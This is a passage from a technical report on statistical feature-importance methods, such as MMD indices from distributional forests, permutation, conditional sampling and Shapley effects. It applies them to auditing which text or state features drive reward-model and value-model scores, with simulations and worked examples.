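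Two forests fitted to the same data will have somewhat different weights because of the randomness in the trees, so the numerator is positive even for an irrelevant feature. Bénard and colleagues therefore fit one more forest with all the features and new random draws, and subtract its ratio from every index. With 15 features, this takes 17 fits, one for the original forest, one for this null refit and one for each feature. The paper also describes projected forests, which avoid refitting for each feature.

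They prove that the estimate converges to the true index as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the output distribution changes smoothly with the features, that each tree uses half of its data to choose the splits and the other half to fill the leaves, and that the features have a joint density that is nowhere close to zero. Forests routinely handle yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a bulleted list, but these features have no density, so the theorem does not strictly cover many audits of text.

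### How the index performed

In the most informative simulation, ten normally distributed inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.5, except for a correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_{10}$. The output had mean $2X_1 + X_2$ and standard deviation $2(|X_3|+|X_4|+|X_5|)$, so two features shifted the mean, three changed the spread and the other five had no effect. Bénard and colleagues drew 3,000 examples, fitted 500 trees and repeated this ten times. They compared their index with three alternatives. Split frequency, the measure built into the forest's software package, counts how often the trees split on a feature. Permutation shuffles a feature's column without refitting and records the loss of accuracy. Sobol-MDA estimates the total Sobol index of the mean from an ordinary forest.

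| Feature | Effect on the output | MMD index | Split frequency | Permutation | Sobol-MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | mean | 0.181 | 0.649 | 6.47 | 0.014 |
| $X_2$ | mean | 0.072 | 0.062 | 1.33 | 0.012 |
| $X_3$ | spread | 0.065 | 0.050 | −0.52 | −0.004 |
| $X_4$ | spread | 0.073 | 0.056 | −0.90 | −0.004 |
| $X_5$ | spread | 0.073 | 0.059 | −0.62 | −0.003 |
| $X_{10}$ | none | 0.010 | 0.096 | 2.56 | −0.006 |
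| $X_6$ to $X_9$ | none | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.003 to −0.001 |

Only the MMD index ranked all five relevant features above the rest. Split frequency and permutation both put the irrelevant $X_{10}$ second because it resembles $X_1$. Sobol-MDA avoided this error but could not detect the three features that change the spread, as expected of an index for the mean. The MMD values for $X_2$ to $X_5$ lie within about one or two standard deviations of one another, so their order means little, but the gap between them and $X_{10}$ is much larger.

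A second simulation had two outputs and ten independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first output was uniform between $X_1$ and $X_1 + 1$, and the second was uniform between 0 and $X_2$. With 500 examples, the index was 0.68 for $X_1$, 0.41 for $X_2$ and below 0.001 for every other input. The values stayed roughly constant in samples of up to 10,000. Adding 990 irrelevant inputs lowered the two indices to 0.57 and 0.29, but no irrelevant input scored above about 0.02. An auditor can therefore include many candidate features and still identify the ones that matter, at least when their effects are this strong.

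Split frequency ranked $X_2$ above $X_1$ in both versions, which Bénard and colleagues take as evidence that it can mislead. Split frequency doesn't estimate the MMD index, but whether $X_1$ matters more is less clear. $X_1$ shifts an output without changing its spread, while $X_2$ changes both the mean and the spread, and the weight of each kind of change depends on the bandwidth.

In a third simulation, the output was a random curve recorded at 30 points. $X_1$ set its overall level and $X_2$ set how quickly it wiggled. The index was 0.70 for $X_1$, 0.34 for $X_2$ and at most 0.03 for the others. $X_2$ changes only how strongly neighbouring points on the curve move together, so an analysis of one point at a time would miss it. Similarly, a reward model with separate scores for helpfulness and verbosity could have a feature that changes how closely the two scores are linked without changing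 either score's own distribution.

On real data, Bénard and colleagues used recursive elimination: they removed the least important feature, refit the forest, recomputed every index, and repeated this until three features remained. If the index works, the forest's predictions should stay accurate for as long as possible. They ran the procedure 40 times on each of nine datasets, with 8 to 263 features and 2 to 16 outputs, and summed the held-out MMD loss over all the steps. On six datasets, the total loss was lower than with elimination by split frequency by more than the sum of the two standard deviations. On the building energy dataset, which had eight features, the two methods' top three features did not overlap.

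The other three datasets showed no clear gain. On the birth data, the MMD index did slightly worse (−0.328 against −0.329), and on the air-quality data, the difference was within the noise. In both, the loss stayed flat over most steps because few features mattered, so almost any order of removal worked equally well. On the jura data, only the last removal made a difference.

None of the nine datasets contains the outputs of a reward or value model, and all of them have several outputs, whereas most reward models give a single score. Koemen (2026) suggests that this difference matters in *Distributional Split Criteria for Random Forests*, which compares splitting by MMD with splitting by the mean in otherwise identical forests. MMD splitting clearly helped with several outputs. With one output, it helped on California house prices and on simulations with strong effects on the spread, but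 mean splitting predicted the distribution of white-wine ratings better. His explanation is that MMD splitting divides its sensitivity between the mean and other properties of the distribution, which helps only if the effects on those properties are strong enough to estimate from the few examples in a node.

### A simulation in which the forest missed the spread

Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for the forest in *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions*. They drew 2,000 examples with 15 independent features. The output was normally distributed with mean $X_1$ and standard deviation $0.25|X_2| + 0.1$, and the other 13 features had no effect on it. They dropped one feature at a time, refitted the model, and scored each feature by the squared difference between the densities predicted before and after.

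They did this with distributional random forests and with their own boosting method, which sums a long series of small trees to predict many quantiles of the output, then turns the quantiles into a smooth density. Both methods ranked $X_1$ first. Only boosting gave $X_2$ a score clearly higher than those of the irrelevant features, and Chapelle and colleagues conclude that the forest did not effectively capture dependence beyond the mean.

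This seems to contradict the table above, where the forest found three features that affect only the spread. The choice of score is unlikely to explain the difference, because a squared difference between densities behaves like a squared MMD with a very narrow bandwidth, and narrow bandwidths favour features that change the spread. They describe no null refit, but subtracting its score would lower every feature's score by the same amount and leave the gaps unchanged.

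A likelier reason is that $X_1$ strongly affects the mean. In their design, it accounts for about 64% of the output's variance, while the conditional mean accounts for only about 19% in the ten-input simulation by Bénard and colleagues. When one feature shifts the mean this much, the trees make their early splits on that feature. By the time those splits have captured the shift, each node has few examples left, which makes the spread hard to estimate. This fits Koemen's account, although neither he nor Chapelle and colleagues tested it on this design. Tuning may also have contributed, since they chose the number of boosting steps by cross-validation and left most of the forest's settings at their defaults.

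Low importance in a forest is therefore weak evidence that a feature does not affect the spread, particularly if another feature strongly affects the mean. An auditor could repeat the analysis with boosting, or subtract the predicted mean from each score and fit the forest to the residuals, so that differences in the mean no longer influence the splits.

### Retraining the reward model

For a reward model, "refit" can mean two things. The auditor can retrain the reward model on the preference data without the feature, which tests whether a model without the feature could predict the judges' choices equally well. Alternatively, the auditor can leave the reward model alone, fit a surrogate that predicts its scores from named features, and refit the surrogate without the feature. This tests whether the trained model's scores reflect the feature.

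Retraining alone would have missed the feature that caused the feeding robot's failure. The signed and absolute distances were almost indistinguishable in the training data, so a model retrained without the signed distance would be almost as accurate. But the original model depended on the signed distance, and a surrogate fitted to its scores would reveal this if the sample included states with the spoon behind the head.

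A version of the first question can be asked about human ratings, without a reward model. The regression in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used two groups of text features. One group represented qualities that participants had said they valued, and the other contained features the survey had not asked about, including length. Dropping the first group lowered the explained variance from 25.6% to 23.1%, and dropping the second lowered it to 22.6%, so the features the survey had not asked about contributed at least as much as the stated qualities.

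Dropping a feature and retraining is straightforward when the model takes a list of numbers as input. For example, an auditor can remove battery charge from the inputs to a delivery robot's value model and retrain it on the same returns. An auditor can't remove length this way from a model that reads text, because length is not a separate input.

Some reward models take measured features alongside the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* trained ten language models as reward models, first on text alone and then with four extra inputs (length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and the similarity of the response to the prompt). With text alone, every model scored below 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of preferred from rejected responses. With the extra inputs, the best model reached 0.84. But all four inputs are computed from the text, so an ideal learner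 would gain nothing from them. The improvement measures what these models failed to extract from the text, and is weak evidence of how much judges care about length.

Another way to retrain without length is to change the training data so that length no longer predicts the preference. *Patterning in Practice* includes a single run of this kind, a baseline that reweights the training data by length alone. On a test with three levels of difficulty, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% on the hard pairs but fell from 87.6% to 46.3% on the easy ones. Because accuracy on the easy pairs fell below chance, the retrained model was not simply the original with its use of length removed.

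Retraining also adds random variation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that copies of a reward model often chose different best responses despite having nearly equal accuracy, so a model retrained without a feature would differ from the original even if the feature were irrelevant. The remedy is again a null refit, here retraining with all the inputs and a new random seed.

### Refitting a surrogate of the scores

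An auditor cannot delete length from a text, so auditing a text reward model usually requires a surrogate. The auditor collects several responses per prompt, measures their features, scores them with the reward model and subtracts each prompt's average from both scores and features. The auditor then trains a forest, the surrogate, to predict the centred scores from the centred features. The forest's only inputs are these features, so deleting the length column removes all information about length except what the other features reveal. All responses to one prompt should go into the same half of the data, training or test, because otherwise the forest's test predictions can benefit from what it learned about that prompt in training.

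This surrogate differs from those commonly used to explain single predictions. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) hides different combinations of words or word fragments in one response, scores the results with the reward model, and fits a small linear model to the scores. The fit shows how much each word or fragment contributed to that response's score, but not whether the reward model favours long answers in general.

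Researchers disagree about whether refitting explains a model. Molnar (2025), quoted by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, argues that refitting shifts the interpretation from a single model to the learning algorithm and how a missing feature affects training. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that a fitted model is only a stand-in for the process that generated the data, and that the important question is which property of that process a method estimates.

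For audits, each side is right about a different kind of refit. If the auditor retrains the reward model, Molnar's objection holds, because the retrained model is no longer the one that developers plan to use. With a surrogate, the data-generating process is the collection of texts plus the trained reward model, so the index is a fixed property of that reward model on those texts. The choice of surrogate affects only the accuracy of the estimate. According to a 2026 result that Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite, averaging several surrogates' predictions before computing the index is generally better than averaging their indices.

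### How a poor surrogate shows itself

A surrogate can be used to study only what it has learned, so the first check is how much of the variation in held-out scores it explains. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed the rewards in several training environments on a judge's score and a set of text features such as hedging, formatting and length. In the Therapy Talk environment, the judge's score alone carried almost no information about the reward, and adding the text features still left a poor fit. The paper attributes the poor fit to how little of that reward can be recovered from the text.

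That explanation does not apply to an ordinary reward model, whose score depends only on the text. If the surrogate explains little, either the list of features is missing something important or the surrogate is too simple. Fitting a more flexible surrogate to the same features helps show which. If the more flexible surrogate explains no more than the first, the auditor probably needs better features.

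If two forests with the same features (the null refit) differ almost as much as forests with and without length, the estimate for length is mostly noise. A clearly negative importance under squared or log loss means the surrogate predicts better without the feature, which is usually a sign that it has overfitted.

A surrogate can explain a high share of the variance without having learned the spread. To check the spread, the auditor can compute the surrogate's 80% prediction intervals and count how many held-out scores fall inside them at different values of each feature. In the simulation by Chapelle and colleagues, a surrogate that predicted the mean perfectly but ignored $X_2$ would have intervals that contain about 80% of the outputs overall, but about 96% where $X_2$ is 0.5 and only about 66% where $X_2$ is 1.5.

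## When features depend on one another

The properties of a text usually depend on one another, as do the coordinates of a robot's state. What one feature adds therefore depends on which others the auditor already knows. Importance can then mean several different quantities, which can differ by a factor of almost 20 on the same model and data.

### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose two jointly normal features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. Given $X_1 = x$, $X_2$ is normal with mean $\rho x$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. Knowing one feature therefore reduces the variance of the other from 1 to 0.19.

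Suppose a model's output is $Y = X_1 + X_2$. Its variance is $1 + 1 + 2\rho = 3.8$. Given $X_1$, the expected output is $1.9X_1$, which has a variance of $1.9^2 = 3.61$, and a variance of 0.19 remains. The first-order and total indices are

$$S_1 = \frac{(1+\rho)^2}{2(1+\rho)} = \frac{1+\rho}{2} = 0.95, \qquad T_1 = \frac{1-\rho^2}{2(1+\rho)} = \frac{1-\rho}{2} = 0.05,$$

and $X_2$ has the same two values by symmetry. With independent features, a total index is never smaller than the first-order index. Here it is 19 times smaller, since each feature is very informative alone and nearly redundant once the other is known.

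The ANOVA decomposition fails in the same example. Its formulas give the effects $f_1 = 1.9X_1$ and $f_2 = 1.9X_2$, which leaves a remainder of $f_{12} = -0.9(X_1+X_2)$, an interaction term for a function that is a plain sum. Because these three effects are strongly correlated, their variances (3.61, 3.61 and 3.08) add up to 10.3 instead of the total variance of 3.8. Subtracting the two first-order indices from 1 gives the interaction a "share" of −0.90.

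Now suppose the output is $Y = X_1$, so the model ignores $X_2$. For $X_1$, the first-order index is 1 and the total index is $1-\rho^2 = 0.19$. The expected output given $X_2$ is $\rho X_2$, so the first-order index of $X_2$ is $\rho^2 = 0.81$. Its total index is 0 because $X_1$ determines the output.

A feature's Shapley effect is its contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features' values can be learned. With two features, each one adds its first-order index when it comes first and its total index when it comes last, so its Shapley effect is the average of those two indices. The last row of the table gives a fourth quantity, how much the output would vary if the feature varied independently of the other.

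| Question | Index | $Y=X_1+X_2$, either feature | $Y=X_1$, feature $X_1$ | $Y=X_1$, feature $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much variance disappears on learning this feature alone? | First-order | 0.95 | 1 | 0.81 |
| How much remains after learning all the others? | Total | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| How much does it remove on average, over all orders? | Shapley effect | 0.50 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| How much does the output vary if only this feature varies, independently of the rest? | Half the marginal permutation score | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |

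All of these numbers are correct. $X_2$ predicts the output well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. Readers can be misled, though, if they take an auditor's answer to one question as the answer to another. For example, "Length accounts for 81% of the variance in scores" could be true of a reward model that ignores length.

### Marginal permutation and unrealistic inputs

The quantity in the last row of the table seems to show most directly what a model responds to. Marginal permutation, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, estimates this quantity with little computation by shuffling one feature's column and recording how much the fixed model's loss rises.

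Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that for squared loss and a model $g$ that predicts perfectly, the rise equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(X_j, X_{-j}) - g(X_j', X_{-j})\big)^2\big],$$

where $X_j'$ is a draw of feature $j$ made without regard to the other features. For $Y = X_1$, the original and the replacement are independent draws with variance 1, so their average squared difference is 2, and half of that is 1. Shuffling $X_2$ changes nothing.

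These numbers are reliable only if the model is right everywhere, including at inputs that never occur. The gap between $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the original data and 1.41 after shuffling, so many of the new pairs lie far from any real example. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy. An auditor who shuffles the pregnancy column queries the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women.

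They tested the consequences on a linear function of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the others had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With independent features, random forests and small neural networks fitted to 2,000 examples ranked the features correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked them above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolates correctly to regions without data when the true function is linear. The error therefore occurs only when the features are dependent and the learner is flexible, as is usual in practice.

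Hooker and Mentch show the mechanism in a simpler example. They fitted forests to 200 points with $Y = X_1$ plus a little noise and an irrelevant feature $X_2$ whose correlation with $X_1$ was 0.9. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost only on $X_1$. In the empty corner with a large $X_1$ and a small $X_2$, each tree used an average from one of the populated corners. Some trees used the corner where both features are large and others the corner where both are small, so the forest's predictions there also depended on $X_2$. Shuffling moves many points into such corners, so $X_2$ appears to matter.

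Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, present a statistical test for permutation scores that extrapolation has made unreliable, and report that it detects them reliably in simulations and applications. An auditor can use such a test to decide which scores to distrust, but it does not provide better ones.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is querying. Hooker and Mentch's forests approximate an unknown true function, so a strange prediction in a region with no data is an error about that function. When auditing a value network, the auditor is studying the network itself. Its output for a full battery at an improbable distance is a real output, and the only doubt is whether the robot will ever be in that state. Sometimes the fault lies in the unlikely states, as it did for the feeding robot.

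Suppose an auditor fits a surrogate to a text reward model's scores, shuffles the length column, and runs the surrogate on the result. The surrogate's predictions in regions where it had no training data carry no information about the reward model. Permutation scores from surrogates therefore have all the problems that Hooker and Mentch describe.

### Drawing plausible replacements

Conditional sampling replaces a feature with a draw from its distribution given the other features. In the example, it draws the new $X_1$ from a normal distribution with mean $0.9X_2$ and variance 0.19, which keeps each pair realistic. For $Y = X_1$, the original and the replacement are two independent draws from this distribution, so half their average squared difference, which is the total index of $X_1$, is 0.19.

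*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that, in general, half the conditional permutation score under squared loss equals the importance that drop-and-refit estimates. The auditor can therefore fit either an extra model that predicts the output without the feature or one that predicts the feature from the others. Under other losses, the two methods can disagree. If the audited model gives one fixed output per input, the same draws can also be used to estimate the kernel indices. Replacing half the squared difference with 1 minus the Gaussian similarity of the two outputs gives the numerator of the total MMD index.

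The results now depend on how the features are modeled. A common shortcut is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors across examples, and add them back to the predictions. This is correct only if the errors have the same distribution whatever values the other features take. When Borgonovo and colleagues tried it on two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside the range of possible values. To fix this, they first convert each feature to normal scores, replacing its smallest value with the smallest value expected in a normal sample, and so on up to the largest. They shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back, so the new values stay within the observed range. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the normal scores are jointly Gaussian, an assumption known as a Gaussian copula.

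They also propose a method that avoids modelling the features. It divides the feature's range into small intervals and, for each example, compares the model's output at the two ends of the interval containing that example's value, so no input moves far from real data. But the differences shrink as the intervals do, so the index's size depends on the grid. A second version uses squared slopes to deal with this. Both versions suit continuous features, such as the coordinates in some value models, better than yes-or-no features, which have no nearby values.

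*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) estimates a feature's whole conditional distribution instead of only its mean. For each input, it draws many replacements for the feature, runs the fixed model on each, and averages the squared changes in output. This local score is the sum of the variance of the outputs across the replacements and the squared distance between the actual output and the mean output across the replacements. Averaging the local scores over the whole dataset gives the global conditional permutation score. The two parts have equal averages over the dataset, and each equals the drop-and-refit importance, so that importance is one half of the global score.

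One of their simulations shows the benefit of using a full distribution. $X_2$ is standard normal, $X_1$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $|X_2|$, and the model outputs $X_1$. Because $X_1$ varies less when $X_2$ is near 0, the correct local score, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, depends on $X_2$. Methods that shuffle errors use the same spread everywhere and give $x_1^2 + 1$. Both formulas average to 2, so these methods get the global score right but the local scores wrong.

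Shuffling errors can also distort global scores. If the model's output were $X_1X_2$, the true variance given $X_2$ would be $X_2^4$, which averages to 3, whereas shuffled errors would give 2. When the model responds more strongly in some regions than in others, an auditor who wants only a global index still needs the spread of the feature to be right.

Wang and colleagues estimate the conditional distribution with DR-BART, a Bayesian sum of regression trees that predicts densities. Across five simulations, DR-BART had the best average rank of seven methods. When two features were strongly correlated, its mean squared error was 0.004, against 4.4 for marginal permutation. In a simulation with independent features, marginal permutation did better (0.008 against 0.022) because there was no dependence to model. Adding up to 20 irrelevant features barely affected DR-BART's error, but sharply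 increased the error of a competing method that models all features jointly. Wang and colleagues applied their method to hourly bicycle rentals but not to a reward or value model. It would apply directly to a value model that takes coordinates as input, but for a model that takes text, it would apply only to a surrogate.

### Shapley effects and their kernel versions

To define Shapley effects for any number of features $d$, let $v(G)$ be the share of output variation that a set $G$ of features explains together. For variance, $v(G) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_G])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The Shapley effect of feature $j$ is

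$$\mathrm{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{G \not\ni j}\binom{d-1}{|G|}^{-1}\big[v(G\cup\{j\}) - v(G)\big].$$

The sum runs over every set of features that excludes $j$, and the weights count every order of learning the features equally. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players.

Da Veiga obtains kernel versions by changing $v$. In the MMD version, $v(G)$ is the MMD index of the set $G$ divided by the total kernel variation. In the HSIC version, it is the HSIC between $G$ and the output, divided by the HSIC between all the features and the output. With the product kernels that his HSIC decomposition requires, adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's HSIC, so no feature gets a negative share.

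Shapley effects are useful when features are dependent because each effect still lies between 0 and 1, and together they still add up to 1. (If the features leave noise behind, the variance and MMD versions add up to the share the features explain.) Near-duplicates split the credit for what they share instead of both scoring zero. Da Veiga reports that sensitivity analysts now commonly regard Shapley effects as central when inputs are dependent.

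The objection to Shapley effects is that they give 0.405 to $X_2$, a feature the model ignores. Changing the measure of variation does not fix this. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and $Y = X_1$, the average similarity of two outputs is $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$ for unrelated inputs, $1/\sqrt{1.38} = 0.851$ for inputs that share $X_2$, and 1 for inputs that share $X_1$. Knowing $X_2$ alone explains $(0.851-0.577)/(1-0.577) = 0.65$ of the kernel variation, and the MMD-Shapley effect of $X_2$ is half of this, about 0.32.

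Giving $X_2$ credit is consistent with the method's rule that a "null player", a feature that adds nothing to any group, receives nothing, because $X_2$ explains 0.81 of the variance when the auditor knows nothing else. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) shows how much the results depend on the choice of $v$. One alternative is to fix the features in $G$ inside the model and average its output over draws of the other features that ignore the dependence. $X_2$ is then a null player and gets 0, but the model is evaluated on the same unrealistic inputs as in marginal permutation. The two choices agree when features are independent.

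Verdinelli and Wasserman go further and advise against Shapley effects for general use. They point out that most of the feature sets in the formula would make poor predictive models, and question why a measure of importance should depend on them. They also see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. A Shapley effect of 0.2 has no plain meaning, unlike a rise in prediction error. Shapley effects can also hide an important feature by splitting its credit among similar features. If $d$ features are exact copies, each gets $1/d$ of the credit. An auditor who enters five near-identical length measures that together explain 50% of the variance will therefore see about 10% for each, and an unrelated feature that explains 15% would rank above all five.

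These objections limit the use of Shapley effects in an audit but do not rule them out. Shapley effects are useful for choosing candidate features, since a feature that carries much of the signal is unlikely to rank at the bottom unless it has many copies. They are, however, poor evidence that the reward model responds to any particular candidate.

### When redundancy hides a feature

A total index has the opposite weakness. It gives 0.05 to each feature of $Y = X_1+X_2$, although the output depends on both, and this value falls to 0 as the correlation between them approaches 1. Statisticians have proposed several remedies, and each requires a further assumption.

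The simplest approach is to remove correlated features as a group. Removing $X_1$ and $X_2$ together loses all the variance, so the group has an index of 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the feature most strongly correlated with the group, recomputing the index each time, and plotting how it grows. A sharp rise shows that the features duplicate one another. Wang and colleagues also define LUCID scores for groups. In the bicycle data, temperature and season each looked unimportant at times when the two together mattered a good deal, because each largely determines the plausible values of the other.

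Grouping also catches a case that both single-feature indices miss. Suppose the output is $X_1X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent and average to zero, and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$. The first-order index of $X_1$ is 0 because its effect averages out, and its total index is 0 because $X_2$ can replace it. The group of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a total index of 1. However, the auditor has to assume that the group is a sensible unit, because they cannot tell from the result which member the model uses. For $Y = X_1$, the same group also has a total index of 1.

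Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves recommend a small change to drop-and-refit. They divide the rise in squared loss by the variance that remains in the feature after predicting it from the others:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(m(X)-m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid X_{-j}])^2\big]},$$

where $m$ and $m_{-j}$ are the best predictions with and without the feature. In a linear model this equals the feature's squared coefficient. Both features of $Y = X_1+X_2$ get $0.19/0.19 = 1$, and for $Y = X_1$ the scores are 1 and 0, as one would hope.

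The correction assumes that $Y$ is nearly linear in the features. For $Y = X_1^2$, the normalised score is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.9 but 2 when the features are independent, so dependence inflates it. Ordinary random forests also underestimated the score in a simulation with 20 other correlated features, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely fixed this. An auditor who uses a forest as a surrogate for reward scores could do the same.

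Their decorrelated index measures how important the feature would be if it were independent of the others, with its own distribution and the model unchanged. It averages $(m(x_j,x_{-j}) - m_0(x_{-j}))^2$ over independent draws of $x_j$ and $x_{-j}$, where $m_0$ averages $m$ over $x_j$, and divides the result by the feature's variance. Before that division, it equals half the marginal permutation score, as Borgonovo and colleagues prove for a perfect predictor. The index therefore also assumes that the fitted function is correct at feature combinations with little or no data.

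When that assumption fails, the result can be badly wrong. In one simulation, Verdinelli and Wasserman set $Y = 5W$ plus noise and included another feature equal to $3W^2$ plus noise, which leaves large regions without data. The decorrelated estimate was far too small. They call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian bargain". Under perfect correlation, the data cannot determine the decorrelated importance, which they consider a more sensible answer than zero. If the auditor can run a value model at any coordinates, nothing has to be learned from data, so this bias disappears and only the doubt about unrealistic states remains.

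Du and colleagues choose another goal, to describe which measured features carry the predictive signal even if they share it. They convert the features into independent hidden coordinates, compute each coordinate's total index, and pass it back to the original features in proportion to how strongly each one varies with that coordinate. For Gaussian features and a linear output, one such conversion uses the square root of the correlation matrix. With $\rho = 0.9$, it expresses the features as

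$$X_1 = 0.85Z_1 + 0.53Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.53Z_1 + 0.85Z_2,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent with variance 1. If $Y = X_1$, the coordinates have importances of $0.85^2 = 0.72$ and $0.53^2 = 0.28$. Passing them back gives $X_1$ a score of $0.72 \times 0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.28 = 0.595$ and $X_2$ a score of $0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.28 \times 0.72 = 0.405$ (computed before rounding). These are the same as the Shapley effects. The unused feature again gets credit, here by design, and Du and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean a feature is indispensable.

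The scores also depend on the choice of hidden coordinates. As the correlation approaches 1, the formula above gives each feature a score approaching 0.5. For exact copies, the paper's example uses the shared value as one coordinate and unrelated noise as the other, which gives each copy a score of 1. In more complex cases, the conversion depends on a penalty for moving points, a distribution for the coordinates and a smoothing level. Du and colleagues treat all three as part of the definition and vary the smoothing level to see how much the scores change. They mention language models as a motivation, but their tests use simulations and data on HIV's resistance to antibodies.

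### Length, formatting and detail

Suppose an auditor finds that long responses get high scores and wants to know whether the reward model responds to length itself or to the detail that long responses contain. In the example with $Y = X_1$, the total index was 0.19 for the feature in use and 0 for its correlate. Measuring both length and detail and dropping each in turn would likewise answer the auditor's question if the auditor could measure detail exactly.

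Let $L$ be length and $D$ the true amount of detail, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. The auditor cannot observe $D$ and instead counts the names and numbers in each response. This count is $M = D + \text{error}$, where the error is independent and has a variance of 0.5. All the variables are normally distributed. Reward model A scores detail and nothing else, so its output is $D$. The indices for model A are:

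| Feature | First-order | Total (explained variance lost) | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length $L$ | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Count of names and numbers $M$ | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Length ranks first on every index, although the model does not use it. Because $M$ is an imperfect measure of detail, length provides some of the information about detail that $M$ misses, and this contribution counts toward length's total index.

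Reward model B does respond to length. Its output is $0.65L + 0.28M + U$, where $U$ is an unmeasured property of the text with variance 0.14, independent of $L$ and $M$. Up to rounding, length, count and score have the same joint distribution for both models. Every index in this report that uses only these three columns, including kernel distances, conditional sampling and disentangled scores, therefore gives the same results for both, and more data would not distinguish them. Measuring formatting as well would not solve the problem, because the number of bullet points may also stand in for detail that the count missed. A better measure of detail would lower the length index for model A, but the auditor cannot tell from the data how good the measure is.

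An auditor can tell the two models apart by editing responses. If the auditor lengthens a response by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, model A's score stays the same and model B's rises by 0.65. Each model scores both versions directly, so the comparison needs no surrogate and no assumption about how the features vary together in the original responses.

The argument depends on the edit being one that "changes nothing else", and some properties meet this condition more easily than others. Formatting is the easiest, because the auditor can turn a bulleted list into running prose with the same sentences in the same order, which leaves the length and the facts almost unchanged. For detail, the auditor can replace a specific date or name with a vague phrase of about the same length. Length is the hardest, because repeating a point adds length without detail but may itself lower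 the score, and adding polite phrases changes the tone. An auditor can try several kinds of padding, and if each moves the score by a similar amount, length is the most plausible common cause.

If a language model makes the edits, the auditor can compare two rewritten versions, as Reber and colleagues did. It also helps to measure every available feature before and after the edit, and to discard pairs in which any feature other than the intended one changed. This reduces the risk of a hidden change but doesn't eliminate it, because the check covers only features the auditor can measure.

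To compare edited pairs with the indices, the auditor can choose the size of each edit by conditional sampling. The auditor draws a target length from the distribution of lengths among responses with similar formatting and detail, then edits the response to match it. Half the average squared change in score then estimates how much variance plausible differences in length produce by themselves. For model A this is 0. The variance of length among responses with the same count is 0.46, so for model B the estimate is $0.65^2 \times 0.46$, or about 0.20. This value for model B matches the total index of length in the table, which was correct for model B but not for model A.

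## Keeping the computation affordable

Comparing an edited pair of responses takes two model calls, but computing an index for every feature can take hundreds of thousands of calls or a million fitted models, depending on the method. An audit uses compute to call the model under audit, train refitted models, compare outputs with a kernel, and evaluate each set of features. Most shortcuts reduce the compute needed for one of these steps by increasing it for another or by adding an assumption.

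### A budget for 20 features

Suppose an auditor has 20 features and 10,000 scored responses, a model call takes 0.05 seconds, and fitting a forest takes 10 seconds.

| Method | New model calls | Forests to fit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-freeze with 10,000 rows | 220,000 | 0 | 3 hours |
| Drop-and-refit | 0 | 22 | 4 minutes |
| Exact Shapley effects by refitting | 0 | 1,048,575 | 121 days |

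Pick-freeze makes 10,000 × (20 + 2) = 220,000 model calls, and works only if the auditor can set the features independently. Drop-and-refit uses the existing scores and fits 22 forests, made up of one with all the features, one null refit and 20 reduced forests. Exact Shapley effects need a forest for each of the $2^{20} - 1$ = 1,048,575 nonempty subsets of the 20 features. How the methods rank by running time depends on how long each model call and each forest fit takes. If a small value network takes a millisecond per call, pick-freeze finishes in about 4 minutes.

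Grouping features reduces all three computational requirements. With the 20 features in five groups, pick-freeze exchanges a whole group of columns at once and makes 70,000 calls, while Shapley effects for the groups need only 32 subsets. If a group has a total index near zero, the auditor can discard all its members. Otherwise, the auditor has to divide the group to learn which members matter.

The auditor can estimate the Shapley effects of single features by averaging over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order needs at most 19 new forests, so 100 orders take about 5 hours. A feature's contribution in any order lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across orders is at most 0.5. The standard error after 100 orders is at most 0.05, not counting errors in the forests themselves. This precision is enough to distinguish effects of 0.3 and 0.1, but not 0.06 and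 0.03.

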